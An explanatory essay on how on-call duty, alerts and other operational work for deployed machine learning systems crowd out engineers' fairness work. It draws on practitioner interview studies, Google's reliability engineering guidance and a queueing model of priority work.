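# How operational work crowds out fairness work on deployed machine learning systems

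## What engineers must do after a machine learning system goes live

A machine learning system is software that makes predictions from patterns in past data. Such systems rank social media feeds, screen payments for fraud and answer customers' questions. Machine learning (ML) engineers build, release and maintain them. Much of their job begins at deployment, when they release a model into a live service and its outputs start to affect people. They then have to keep the service available, fast, secure and accurate, which is called operational work. The service may also treat some groups of people worse than others, and checking for this and fixing it also takes engineers' time.

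For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 ML engineers to learn what their job consists of. The interviews took place by video call during the 2021–22 academic year and lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. Six engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at mid-sized firms and six at companies with 1,000 or more, in fields from banking to autonomous vehicles. All but two were in the United States. The researchers found the first interviewees through their professional networks and later ones partly through open calls online. This sample can show what kinds of work exist, but not how common each kind is. The interview questions covered building, testing, monitoring and repairing models, but not fairness.

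The engineers described their work as a loop. They prepare data, experiment with changes to the model, evaluate and deploy those that look promising, then monitor the live system and respond when something breaks, which usually sends them back to the data.

### One recommender, from data to release

In a hypothetical short-video app, a recommender system chooses which of millions of clips to show each user every time the user opens the app. Meta (2025) describes Instagram's recommender as a funnel. The first stage retrieves candidates using little compute, an early ranking stage narrows them down, and a late stage applies the most compute-intensive models to the few that remain. Those models predict what the user will do with each item, such as liking it or following its creator, and the system combines the predictions to rank the items. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, partly because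 comments, notifications and Stories each need their own rankings and partly because engineers are always testing variants.

The raw material is a log of what users watched, skipped and liked. In larger companies, data engineers run the scheduled jobs that collect and clean this log. ML engineers then take the cleaned log and decide which facts about a user or a clip to give the model as inputs, called features. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*. In their account, a legal team reviews each data request and rules out some features, including sensitive personal attributes, while a data team works out the technical side of access.

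The next step is training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the logged behaviour as closely as possible. Engineers also experiment to find changes that improve the result. The one engineer in Shankar and colleagues' sample who worked on recommender systems put most effort into new features, and had stopped running many experiments in parallel to work on one idea at a time, for about a week each.

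This part of the 2021–22 evidence is now dated. Meta (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes experiments on the company's ad-ranking models, launches the training runs, debugs failures and continues for days or weeks, while engineers approve the plan and the computing budget. In its first use, three engineers covered eight models, compared with two engineers per model before. Those figures cover only experimentation. Meta gives none for maintaining live models, where the change looks smaller. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does most of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up the monitors, investigating problems and responding to them.

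Logged data shows only how users reacted to clips that the old model chose, and nobody knows how they will react to the new model's choices until they see them. So engineers release the new model in stages. One person interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described deploying first to test machines, then to two successively larger groups of servers, then to everyone. Retraining ran automatically, but engineers reviewed the measurements and approved each promotion by hand. Product managers and analysts helped choose the measure that a new version had to improve, such as the share of users who click. According to Yan and colleagues, the fairness team (specialists who review other teams' systems for unfairness) usually doesn't give its view until this point, when real users are already on the new model.

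To launch a new model, engineers also have to find out how many requests it can handle. At Instagram, they used to copy the whole service and send it duplicated traffic to find its breaking point, which could easily take two days. They then moved users to the new version in steps of about 20%, because they didn't have enough spare machines to run the old and new versions side by side. Meta has since automated most of this, and launches have gone from a few a week to more than ten. Each launch changes a live service, so someone must be ready to undo it.

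### Why a live model needs continuing care

A deployed model gets worse if it isn't updated, because users and content change. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Recommendation accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after one. These models store a row of numbers for each user and each item in an enormous table, and a row that isn't refreshed can't reflect a user's new interest or clips posted that morning. In ByteDance's system, more than 10% of the table changed within ten minutes of training. One Chinese video company has reported a table of 200 terabytes, and copying a tenth of a table that size to the machines that serve users would take over 26 minutes on a common type of network link. Keeping a model fresh is therefore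 a separate engineering job from improving it.

The content also goes stale. Google Discover, a personalised feed with billions of monthly users, has to stop showing an article once a newer one supersedes it or people lose interest in it. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a filter for both cases cut users' complaints about stale items by 54.9% over a two-year deployment.

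The usual remedy is retraining on recent data. Shankar and colleagues' interviewees retrained at intervals ranging from hours to several months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". The recommender engineer's team started the next training run when the last one finished, every three or four hours. Retraining also carries a risk, because a model that adapts quickly may lose older patterns that later return. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes a way to test for this trade-off.

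Broken inputs are harder to notice than ageing ones. The same recommender engineer recalled a feature that had been missing half its values for a "long time". The service kept running, but it ranked with less information. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide for practitioners, describes a data table behind the Google Play app store that had gone six months without an update. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

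Engineers must also keep the servers responsive as traffic changes. When more people open an app at once, each request tends to take longer, and many services slow down abruptly beyond some level of load. The recommender that Yu and colleagues studied had to answer 99 of every 100 requests within 20 milliseconds, even during unpredictable bursts of traffic.

An overloaded server causes slow or failed requests, which show up in the measurements that engineers have long kept for any web service. Those measurements may not reveal a feature with half its values missing, because the model can still answer every request on time and in the right format, but with worse recommendations. Naveed and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which can deteriorate while the service stays up.

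### Uptime, latency and on-call duty

Engineers have standard terms for the faults that stop or slow a service, many of them set out in Google's handbook on keeping large services reliable. Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request. Uptime, or availability, is the share of time the service is usable. A service level objective is a numerical target for a measure like these; Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example that 99% of requests of a certain type should finish in under 100 milliseconds.

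A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an uptime target of 99.9% allows a service to be down for 43.2 minutes that month, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. At 99.99%, the limit is 4.32 minutes.

Very large services are rarely down everywhere at once, so engineers often measure availability by the share of requests that succeed instead of by minutes of uptime. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a target of 99.99%, which allows 250 failed requests a day. Google does not aim for 100% because the next small gain in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users whose phones and networks fail more often than the service would not notice the improvement.

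To stay within such limits, engineers set thresholds on what they measure. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the monitoring system sends an alert. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* sorts alerts by whether they go to a ticket queue, an email address, or a pager. An alert sent to a pager, called a page, interrupts a person immediately, even at home or asleep.

During on-call duty, a named engineer must respond to alerts, often at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users see directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for less than five minutes a month, which helps explain why alerts take priority over almost every other task. The ML engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues took on-call shifts of one or two weeks. The engineer on call opened a ticket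 for each incident and wrote a report at the end of the shift. Telling real alerts from false ones was a sizeable part of the job.

During an incident, engineers first try to get any working version running again. Several interviewees kept an older or simpler model ready for this, and the recommender engineer described switching to a less profitable one and accepting the loss.

Companies have begun to set targets for the quality of predictions too. Shankar and colleagues describe an image classifier that must be right 95% of the time. Instagram's engineers check each prediction using two measures, calibration and normalised entropy. Calibration is the predicted rate of an action divided by the observed rate, so a model that predicts that 6% of users will click when 5% do scores 1.2. Normalised entropy compares the model's error with that of always guessing the average rate, and a score of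 1 means that the model is no better than that guess. If either measure leaves its expected range for any of a model's predictions, the whole model counts as unstable. Meta says these checks uncovered problems that teams had not known about. But a model can have a calibration of exactly 1 across all users while predicting too high a rate for one group and too low a rate for another.

### How an average hides a fairness issue

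Suppose the video app has a model that screens clips and holds back those unfit to recommend. Human reviewers judge 10,000 clips acceptable, and engineers check what the model did with them. The reviewers' verdict serves as the ground truth, the correct answer that engineers compare with the model's prediction. The model wrongly held back 500 of the clips, an error rate of 5%, which would just meet a 95% target. In this invented example, the error rate differs by the language of the clip.

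| Acceptable clips | Number checked | Wrongly held back | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Minority language | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Measuring performance separately for each group in this way is called disaggregated evaluation. Creators who work in the minority language lose acceptable clips at more than seven times the rate of the others, but this barely changes the overall error rate because they supply only a tenth of the clips. If their error rate doubled to 46%, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 7.3%. ML engineers already know the technique, and several of those Shankar and colleagues interviewed split their data by customer group to find ordinary bugs.

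A fairness issue exists when a system treats some groups of people worse than others in a way that may be unjustified. The word "may" is needed because the table shows that a gap exists, but not whether it is acceptable. Yan and colleagues make the same distinction, using "bias" for a systematic skew in outcomes and "fairness" for the ethical question of whether the skew is acceptable.

People also disagree about what to equalise. One definition requires equal error rates across groups, while another requires that the same share of each group's clips get through. If spammers flooded the minority language, only 60% of its uploads might be acceptable, compared with 90% in the main language. A flawless filter would then have an error rate of zero for both groups, but it would let through 60% of one group's clips and 90% of the other's. To make those shares equal, it would have to pass spam or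 hold back good clips. Recommenders add a conflict between creators and viewers, since wider exposure for little-known creators can mean clips that viewers enjoy less. Other definitions don't concern groups, and instead require that similar individuals receive similar treatment or that the process behind the result be fair.

In many companies, the ML engineer who has to choose a definition of fairness, run the evaluation, trace the cause of the gap and change the model is also responsible for the service's uptime. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed put uptime first. An engineer who could fix a 23% error rate may therefore have to deal with an overloaded server instead.

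## How much time practitioners give to fairness

The most direct figures come from the 11 engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed about building recommenders. All of them said they spent 10% of their time or less on fairness and more than half on building and validating models. Most other research on practitioners looks at how highly they rank fairness or what hinders their work on it, and doesn't measure how much time they spend on it.

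### Eleven engineers at seven large companies

Yan and colleagues held the interviews by video over three weeks in 2022, for 45 minutes to an hour each. Each of the seven companies serves more than a billion customers a year. The participants had three to 12 years of experience, and nine of the 11 did research as well as engineering. The researchers recruited them through social media, by emailing people they knew or had identified as working on recommenders, and by asking participants to suggest others.

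The interviewers began with open questions about a recent project and how the work was organised. They brought up fairness only afterwards, to see how large a part it played in each person's own description of the job. They then asked how much time the person spent on fairness in daily work, and whether the person would prefer to spend more or less.

One engineer put model work at more than 60% of the week. Yan and colleagues give no share for monitoring, on-call duty or dealing with incidents, which have to fit into the remaining time along with preparing data and meeting other teams. The figures therefore can't show that operational work takes up the most time. By the engineers' own account, improving the model did. Even the comparison between model work and fairness work is rough, because the two shares may overlap. These engineers looked for unfair results while validating a model before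 release, and an hour spent that way could count as model work, fairness work or both.

Once a model was live, the engineers were mainly concerned with matters such as uptime, which they reported putting ahead of fairness fixes. One of them described being "on-call" throughout this period. Unlike an outage, a fairness issue did not seem to them an emergency that someone had to correct at once, and they weighed the fairness team's feedback against the effort of acting on it. Nobody measured how many hours outages took, or whether the engineers got back to the fairness issues later.

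The practitioners all described their work as time-sensitive, and one engineer had not had time to properly read the research on measuring fairness. Most thought more time for fairness could help but were neutral about getting it. One, P1, wished for more but understood how time was divided, because for the company "prioritizing efforts on improving 'important' metrics brings more impact". Another thought the harm done by a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'" and saw no incentive to spend half the working week removing bias.

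This neutrality complicates the idea of crowding out, because engineers who wanted to work on fairness but kept losing the hours to outages would probably ask for those hours back. Most of these engineers did not, although all of them were personally interested in fairness and said that their job explicitly required them to work on it. Most also found it somewhat stressful to balance fairness with their other work. They may have agreed with their employers' priorities or stopped expecting those priorities to change. P1 gave only the company's reasons, so that answer fits either explanation.

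The 10% figure also covers only the engineers. All 11 said their company had a fairness team, but Yan and colleagues did not interview anyone on those teams or count their hours. A company could therefore employ many fairness specialists while its engineers spent very little time on fairness.

### What teams reported in 2019

Fairness was a low priority on many teams when researchers first studied the question systematically in industry. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products in any role. Asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 21% answered "a lot" or "a great deal" and 36% answered "not at all".

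These answers describe priority rather than time. A team might rank fairness highly and still spend few hours on it, or rank it low and then spend weeks on a repair after a newspaper reports a problem. The survey also contains a rough measure of what teams did. Of the respondents who reached the question, 49% (about 31% of the whole sample) said their team had found a potential fairness issue. About 21% of the whole sample said their team had tried to fix one. Some people left the survey partway through, so the difference between 31% and 21% may overstate how many teams found an issue and did not try to fix it.

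Holstein and colleagues had based the survey on interviews with 35 people on 25 teams at ten large companies. Six product managers were interviewed for half an hour each, followed by 29 people in a range of roles for 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers tried to recruit some interviewees by finding news reports of biased products and writing to the teams responsible. They acknowledge that this probably gave them people with an unusually strong interest in fairness. Many interviewees had put a lot of effort into fairness without feeling that their managers supported it, and they often did the work on their own time. Estimates of how people divide their working week might leave out those hours.

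Limited time also stopped some projects. A few teams that had no data on individual users' race or gender tried to check for unfairness using figures for whole regions or organisations. Each soon gave up, citing a lack of time and people to work out a method.

Attitudes have changed since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, the latest from August 2025. Many developers in the early studies had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, while those in recent studies can usually explain why it matters, even if it isn't their job. Oldfield and colleagues compared the results of their 2024 survey with the 2019 results and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important, though the two samples differed. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023,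 and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Practice has changed too, at least in some companies. According to Deng and colleagues, fairness testing before 2023 mostly depended on individual enthusiasts or followed a public incident. Many practitioners in later studies describe established procedures, and for some developers testing has become a habit. The reviewers nevertheless conclude that people who recognise that fairness is important do not always prioritise it day to day. They don't report how many hours anyone spends on it. The growth of specialist jobs makes those hours harder to estimate, because if specialists take over the testing, a company may spend more time on fairness in total while each ML engineer spends less.

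Practitioners' answers also depend on whether researchers ask about principles or projects. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance than the reverse. Practitioners who are asked what they did on their own projects usually report putting performance first.

### Deadlines before release

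For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 people whose AI projects spanned 23 countries. They recruited mainly through an open call on LinkedIn for people with experience of AI projects. The call deliberately did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. The participants were very different from the engineers at the seven large companies. Most worked in teams of four to 12. One had never heard the term fairness used in this sense, and another thought a model with more than 80% accuracy was fair by definition.

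The interviewers asked how these people weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four considered it a core value. One interviewee called it "the last priority" and put the deadline first. Another said they would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness issues remained. Two of the four who considered fairness a core value said they would extend a deadline for it.

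Practitioners answered much the same way when choosing between fairness and missing features. Sixteen put the features first, three neglected fairness altogether, and two decided case by case. Only five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight. Eleven of the 26 had no technique for promoting fairness, and some of them only looked over the data. Boufaied and colleagues did not ask how many hours practitioners spent on fairness, but people who leave it out of decisions and have no method for working on it are unlikely to give it even a tenth of their time.

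Deadlines were only part of the reason people left fairness out. Several were concerned with the model's performance instead, and one with usability. When asked separately what made fairness hard to identify or apply, 12 people described problems with data, such as too few examples of some groups, and only one mentioned a lack of time.

That seems odd given the remarks about deadlines. A plausible explanation is that people who have already ruled out fairness work have no reason to complain of having too little time for it. Time may also not have been the main obstacle for many of these teams. An engineer with a free afternoon can't test a model on people who are missing from the data, although a team with several free weeks might be able to collect the missing data.

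Time pressure came up more directly at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people there in June and July 2024, for 15 to 25 minutes each (*Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, 2025). The interviewees worked on four projects: a translator from sign language to Portuguese text, a facial recognition system, an educational use of language models, and predictive models for the energy industry. Nine were data scientists, and the rest included testers, designers and programmers.

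The six main interview questions were about how the teams found, tested and managed bias. None was about time, but lack of time was one of the five main difficulties the researchers identified. One participant said that "a great pressure to deliver quick results" had weakened the team's analysis of bias. Another said that the same pressure had sometimes kept the team from investigating bias in depth. De Souza Santos and colleagues don't report how many of the 22 participants raised the problem, so we can't tell whether it was common or limited to a few of them. Ronnie de Souza Santos also worked on the 26-person study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

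### Work after release

Release deadlines and live incidents both take time from fairness work. A team knows a release date in advance, so it can plan a fairness check before then or ask to postpone the release, but an engineer on call can't predict or postpone the next alert.

There is much less evidence about live incidents. Boufaied and colleagues list requirements, design, development and testing as the phases their interviews covered, but not deployment or maintenance. The participants at the South American company talked mostly about testing. Some had not examined how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting, which may well occur in a live system. Shankar and colleagues' interviews covered on-call duty in detail, but not fairness. This leaves Yan and colleagues' 11 interviews as the main evidence that engineers put a live service's uptime ahead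 of fairness fixes.

Many fairness issues are found only after deployment. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often discovered serious issues only after releasing a system, even when they had tested it with users first, and 51% of their survey respondents rated this description as at least "very" accurate. Issues in recommenders are especially likely to be found late because users' reactions are hard to predict. P1 told Yan and colleagues that it was "not rare" to find another bias after deployment. The fairness team's comments also tend to come after release, so fairness work often reaches engineers when they are already on call. Researchers have studied this period least.

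### How reliable the figures are

Eleven people are too few to establish what is typical, even when they all give the same answer. If one in five recommender engineers at such companies spent more than 10% of their time on fairness, a random sample of 11 would still have about a 9% chance (0.8^11) of including none of them. Yan and colleagues did not sample at random, and some of their participants shared an employer, so the real uncertainty is greater. They claim that the problems exist and affect large recommenders, but not that their findings are common.

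The participants were also volunteers, and Yan and colleagues think fairness probably mattered more to them than to recommender engineers in general. If so, the usual share of time spent on fairness may be well below 10%. The 26-person study is consistent with this, since its recruiters didn't mention fairness and most participants left it out of their decisions. But many of those participants worked in small teams on other kinds of system, so the difference between the studies may have little to do with who volunteered.

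Participants may also have described their employers too kindly or too harshly. Some of Yan and colleagues' interviewees worried about revealing confidential information, and the researchers let people choose written notes instead of a recording. Holstein and colleagues encountered similar worries, and some people they approached refused to take part because they feared the press would name their company. Nobody knows whether those who refused spent more or less time on fairness than those who took part.

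Estimating how much of one's time goes to a task is difficult, and the question did not define fairness work or specify a period. An engineer who works on fairness for two full weeks before a launch and not at all for the next five months has spent about 8% of that time on it, but might give a different estimate depending on the month of the interview. Yan and colleagues did not check the estimates against calendars or work records. "10% or less" is best read as "a small part of the job" and is too imprecise for comparing, say, 5% with 8%.

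The interviews are also more than four years old, although the study came out in 2025. Since then, companies have begun to hand some model experiments to AI agents, and running such experiments was a large part of these engineers' work. This could free time for fairness, but employers can instead have each engineer look after more models, as Meta did in ad ranking. Meanwhile, some companies have made fairness testing routine. The 2022 shares may now be too high or too low, and no newer survey appears to have asked ML engineers how many hours they give to fairness.

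Diaries can measure this time more accurately. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) asked software engineers at one company to fill in a form after every activity of the day. Forty-six people recorded two days each, and the researchers collected 97 days of diaries in all, which they compared with a measure of focused work computed from the engineers' computer logs. The study wasn't about fairness, but the same form could record fairness checks, model work and incidents separately. The diary would need to run for longer than a day or two, since engineers may do most of their fairness work in a few concentrated periods.

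Work records are another possible source of evidence. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) draws on issues, the written threads where developers discuss bugs and planned changes, from 85 machine learning projects. The researchers searched the issues for topics such as fairness and then surveyed the projects' contributors. They chose projects that already applied responsible AI principles, so the sample can't show how much attention fairness gets in general. A count of topics also can't show how long anyone worked on them, because a single issue might take ten minutes or a month.

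No time-diary or work-log study of fairness work appears to have been published. The wider literature also relies mainly on self-reports. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nearly everything known about practitioners' time therefore comes from their own accounts.

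A test of crowding out would also need measurements from before and after a surge in operational work, and nobody seems to have published those either. On-call rotations are a convenient way to collect them. Where shifts last a week or two, a company could compare the same person's fairness hours on and off call. If the hours fell during a shift and rose above their usual level afterwards, operational work would only be delaying fairness work. If they fell and the engineer never made them up, operational work would be crowding it out. If they were equally low on and off call, the cause would have to be something else, such as the demands of model work or the engineer's incentives.

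## How urgent operational work fills the available time

On-call engineers' operational work includes more than unpredictable alerts. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* also counts tickets, which may allow hours, days or weeks for a response, and ongoing duties such as supervising a gradual release. Much of this work is unplanned, and even a request that can wait interrupts someone, because they have to decide how urgent it is.

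The recommender engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed did not treat fairness issues as emergencies. A task with no deadline gets whatever time remains after on-call alerts and tickets that are due, and nobody knows in advance how much that will be. Google's chapter gives the example of Fred, an invented engineer with a whole Monday free for his own projects. He may still make no progress on them, because the ticket system may assign him a job due that day, a colleague on call may need his expertise, or a release he has been supervising for weeks may go wrong.

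Routine work already takes up much of the week. *Time Warp* (2025) reports that software developers at Microsoft spent about 12% of a typical week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding and 9% on debugging, with the rest divided among many smaller activities. The amounts varied widely from person to person.

### What 91 practitioners reported

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) took a broader view of this workload in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveying 91 people with experience of ML systems. (This is separate from the 2026 review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues.) The questionnaire had 25 questions, nine of them open-ended. The researchers recruited 63 respondents through LinkedIn and X, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They gave the Prolific group four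 extra questions to check attention and relevant experience, and discarded two poor responses.

The respondents lived in 11 countries, but most were in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Only 24% were ML engineers. Almost as many were software developers, and the others included project managers and data scientists. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and just over half had worked with ML systems for three years or less.

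In this group, 70% had encountered problems in live systems. Of the problems they described, 38% concerned the quality of the model's output, 25% slow responses and 14% infrastructure. One respondent gave the example of Black Friday sales crashing recommendation engines.

Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it took to find and fix a problem. Of the respondents, 16% took less than a day, 44% one or two days, 23% three to five days, 4% a week and 12% more than a week. About 40% therefore needed three days or more.

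These answers don't measure hours of labour, because a problem that stays open for a week may occupy an engineer all week or for an hour a day. Google reports that its engineers spend an average of six hours on an on-call incident, including the written report and follow-up fixes. The survey answers also don't show how often problems occurred, and a team with one five-day problem a year loses far less time than a team with a one-day problem every week.

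Monitoring for problems also takes time. When the researchers asked in an open question what made monitoring difficult, only 34% of the participants (about 31 people) answered. The largest theme in their answers, at 40%, was operational overhead, which included learning and adapting tools and dealing with false alarms, as well as paying for storage and computing power. Setting up the monitors came next at 31%, followed by connecting them to the ML system (21%) and problems with data (8%).

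Forty per cent of such a small group is about a dozen people, and those who found monitoring a burden may have been the most likely to answer. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the comments help explain it. One respondent said that a monitoring tool "required significant time to implement new monitoring requirements". A team adding a fairness measure to such a tool would also need significant time.

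### False alarms and the on-call week

Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had set alerts on every input and every prediction of their models, so alerts often went off when the model was working well enough. One engineer, who worked on a recommender system, ignored most of them, said that "90% of them aren't immediate", and could recall only one period in years of work when an alert had meant getting up at night to fix something. But someone still had to acknowledge each alert, and engineers can't tell which ones matter without looking at them.

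Better thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but an engineer in cloud computing said that no one knew how to set them. A threshold that is too tight causes false alarms, and one that is too loose misses real faults. Staff turnover makes this worse, because engineers who inherit thresholds may not understand why their predecessors chose them.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many false or trivial alerts. Shankar and colleagues found that it mostly affected engineers during on-call shifts, and that some responded by silencing alerts, which could hide a real drop in performance. Experienced engineers preferred to keep the alerts and filter them by eye, because they could still learn something about the system from a familiar false alarm. Google warns that an unimportant alert every hour disrupts other work and can make engineers less attentive to serious ones. Neither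 source reports how many serious alerts engineers missed.

New engineers find on-call duty especially hard. A manager of ML engineers in advertising said that they "freak out in the first 2 rotations", so the team had them shadow a colleague until they knew the patterns. The company was also building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of the same type. This could save a lot of time, but it could also hide an important type of alert that engineers had ignored for lack of time.

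The smaller the team, the more often each person is on call. Google normally has two people on call at once, a main responder and a backup. Each engineer is therefore on call a quarter of the time in a team of eight, a third in a team of six, and would be on call half the time in a team of four. Google advises managers to expect no project work from an engineer during an on-call week, so a team of four with this arrangement could lose half its project time even if nothing broke. Smaller companies may have only one person on call or nobody at all, but Naveed and colleagues did not ask about this.

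Urgent repairs can also create later work. One engineer's system kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Retraining the model would have meant relabelling its training data, so the engineer added a simple text-matching rule. Shankar and colleagues found that such rules accumulate, and the recommender engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved. Engineers must maintain the rules along with the model. Ten of the 18 interviewees described a shared queue of bugs, often longer than their team could clear promptly.

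### A queue in which urgent jobs always go first

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how urgent work delays everything behind it. Suppose one engineer receives urgent jobs and fairness jobs, and drops any fairness job as soon as an urgent one arrives. Let *u* be the share of the engineer's capacity that urgent work needs and *f* the share that fairness work needs. The lecture notes *The M/M/1 system with priorities* give the average time from the arrival of a fairness job to its completion, measured in average job lengths:

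1 / ((1 − *u*)(1 − *u* − *f*))

If fairness work needs a tenth of capacity and urgent work needs half, the result is 1/(0.5 × 0.4), or 5 job lengths. If urgent work needs 80% of capacity, the result is 1/(0.2 × 0.1), or 50 job lengths.

| Capacity needed by urgent work | Spare capacity | Time to finish an urgent job | Time to finish a fairness job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.5 | 8.3 |
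| 70% | 20% | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| 85% | 5% | 6.7 | 133 |

*Times are in average job lengths. Fairness work needs 10% of capacity in every row.*

If the average job took six hours, five job lengths would be 30 working hours, or less than a week. Fifty job lengths would be 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks.

The formula comes from counting unfinished jobs. The average number is (*u* + *f*)/(1 − *u* − *f*), whatever order the engineer takes them in. Of these, *u*/(1 − *u*) are urgent, because fairness jobs never delay urgent ones. When urgent work needs 80% of capacity, there are nine unfinished jobs on average and four are urgent, which leaves five fairness jobs. By Little's law, the average number of unfinished jobs equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time from arrival to completion. One fairness job arrives every ten job lengths on average, so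 each takes an average of 5/0.1 = 50 job lengths to complete, including waiting.

A fairness job waits for 45 of those 50 job lengths before the engineer starts it. Once work has begun, the remaining time *T* consists of the job itself and the interruptions, so *T* = 1 + *uT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *u*), or 5 job lengths. Letting the engineer finish any job already under way would therefore cut the total only from 50 to 46. If the engineer took all jobs in order of arrival, each kind would take 10 job lengths on average. Fairness jobs would finish five times sooner, but urgent ones would take twice as long, which few teams would accept during an outage.

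In every row of the table, the engineer still spends a tenth of the time on fairness and eventually finishes every fairness job. A company that tracked only hours would miss that delays had grown tenfold, and users would keep getting unfair results while they waited for fixes. Fairness work loses hours only when the two kinds of work together need more time than the engineer has. If urgent work needed 95% of the engineer's time, fairness work would get 5%, half of what it needed, and the queue of fairness jobs would grow without limit.

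This example is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured these shares for a real ML team. The formula assumes one engineer, or a team that works as one, with enough capacity for all the work. It also assumes that jobs arrive at random and independently of one another, and that an interrupted job resumes where it stopped. Both kinds of job are assumed to have the same average length, with many short jobs and a few long ones.

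Some of these assumptions are unrealistic. Incidents often cluster, after a bad release or on a busy shopping day, and clusters usually lengthen delays. A fairness repair may also take much longer than a typical ticket. *The M/G/1 priority system* gives a formula that allows for different lengths. If fairness jobs are ten times as long as urgent ones on average, raising urgent work from 50% to 80% of capacity increases the time to complete a fairness job from 2.75 to 14 times its own length, which is about a fivefold rise instead of a tenfold one.

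### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the time lost in switching between tasks. *The M/G/1 priority system*, which is about factory production, suggests that switching may be fairly easy where capacity is mainly labour. Google, however, estimates that an engineer loses "a couple hours of truly productive work" when a project is interrupted for 20 minutes. At that rate, three or four interruptions could use up a working day. The estimate is based on a manager's experience, not a measurement, but even a small loss of time matters when there is little spare capacity. In the table, raising urgent work from 80% to 85% of capacity increases the delay from 50 to 133 job lengths.

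The model also leaves out fatigue. Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes a team in Zürich that took on new services with more alerts just as two people left. To stop a mostly ignored backlog from growing, a new rule required the team to handle tickets within three days. Engineers then had to deal with follow-up tickets immediately after their on-call shifts, when they needed rest, and had too little time for other operational work that had no deadline. As the long hours continued, some burned out or fell ill, and their colleagues had to take on more work. Tasks began to arrive faster than the team could finish them.

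Some of the work that fills an engineer's time may not need doing. Two-thirds of another Google team, which looked after storage systems, moved to other jobs in mid-2016, and tickets piled up. The remaining engineers cleared a backlog of several months in two days, largely by closing tickets that were obsolete, redundant or less urgent than they were marked. Both accounts come from teams that recovered, and neither mentions fairness.

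Managers can also protect time for planned work, which the model leaves out because it always puts urgent jobs first. Google's handbook limits its site reliability engineers, who specialise in keeping services running, to spending at most half their time on operational work, averaged over several months or a year, and at most a quarter on call. Google's *Eliminating Toil* explains that without a limit, toil (manual, repetitive work that leaves the service no better than before) "can quickly fill 100% of everyone's time". Google also allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an average incident takes six hours. In extreme cases, reliability engineers can make a service's developers take over its alerts until it becomes more stable.

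Google also recommends that an engineer spend a whole week, or at least half a day, on either projects or interruptions, to reduce switching between them. A limit on total operational work addresses the shortage of time, but it is realistic only if the team has enough staff or less work.

The limit seems to hold on average at Google, but not for everyone. In the company's quarterly surveys, reliability engineers reported spending about 33% of their time on toil, with individual answers from 0% to 80%. Their largest source of toil was non-urgent messages about the service, ahead of emergencies. *The SRE Report 2026*, from the monitoring software vendor Catchpoint, found a median of 34% in a wider survey of people in reliability work. The report was based on 418 responses, and a quarter of respondents put their share at 50% or more. Automation may reduce these figures. *DrP* (2025) describes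 software that investigates incidents at Meta, and *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI agents for on-call work at Google.

None of these figures is specific to ML engineers, and Google says in a later workbook that its 50% limit may not suit other organisations. Its reliability engineers are supposed to use the protected half of their time for projects that reduce future toil or add features, usually to improve reliability, performance or efficiency. An ML team with the same limit could spend all its protected time making the model more accurate, since model work already took up most of the week for the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed.

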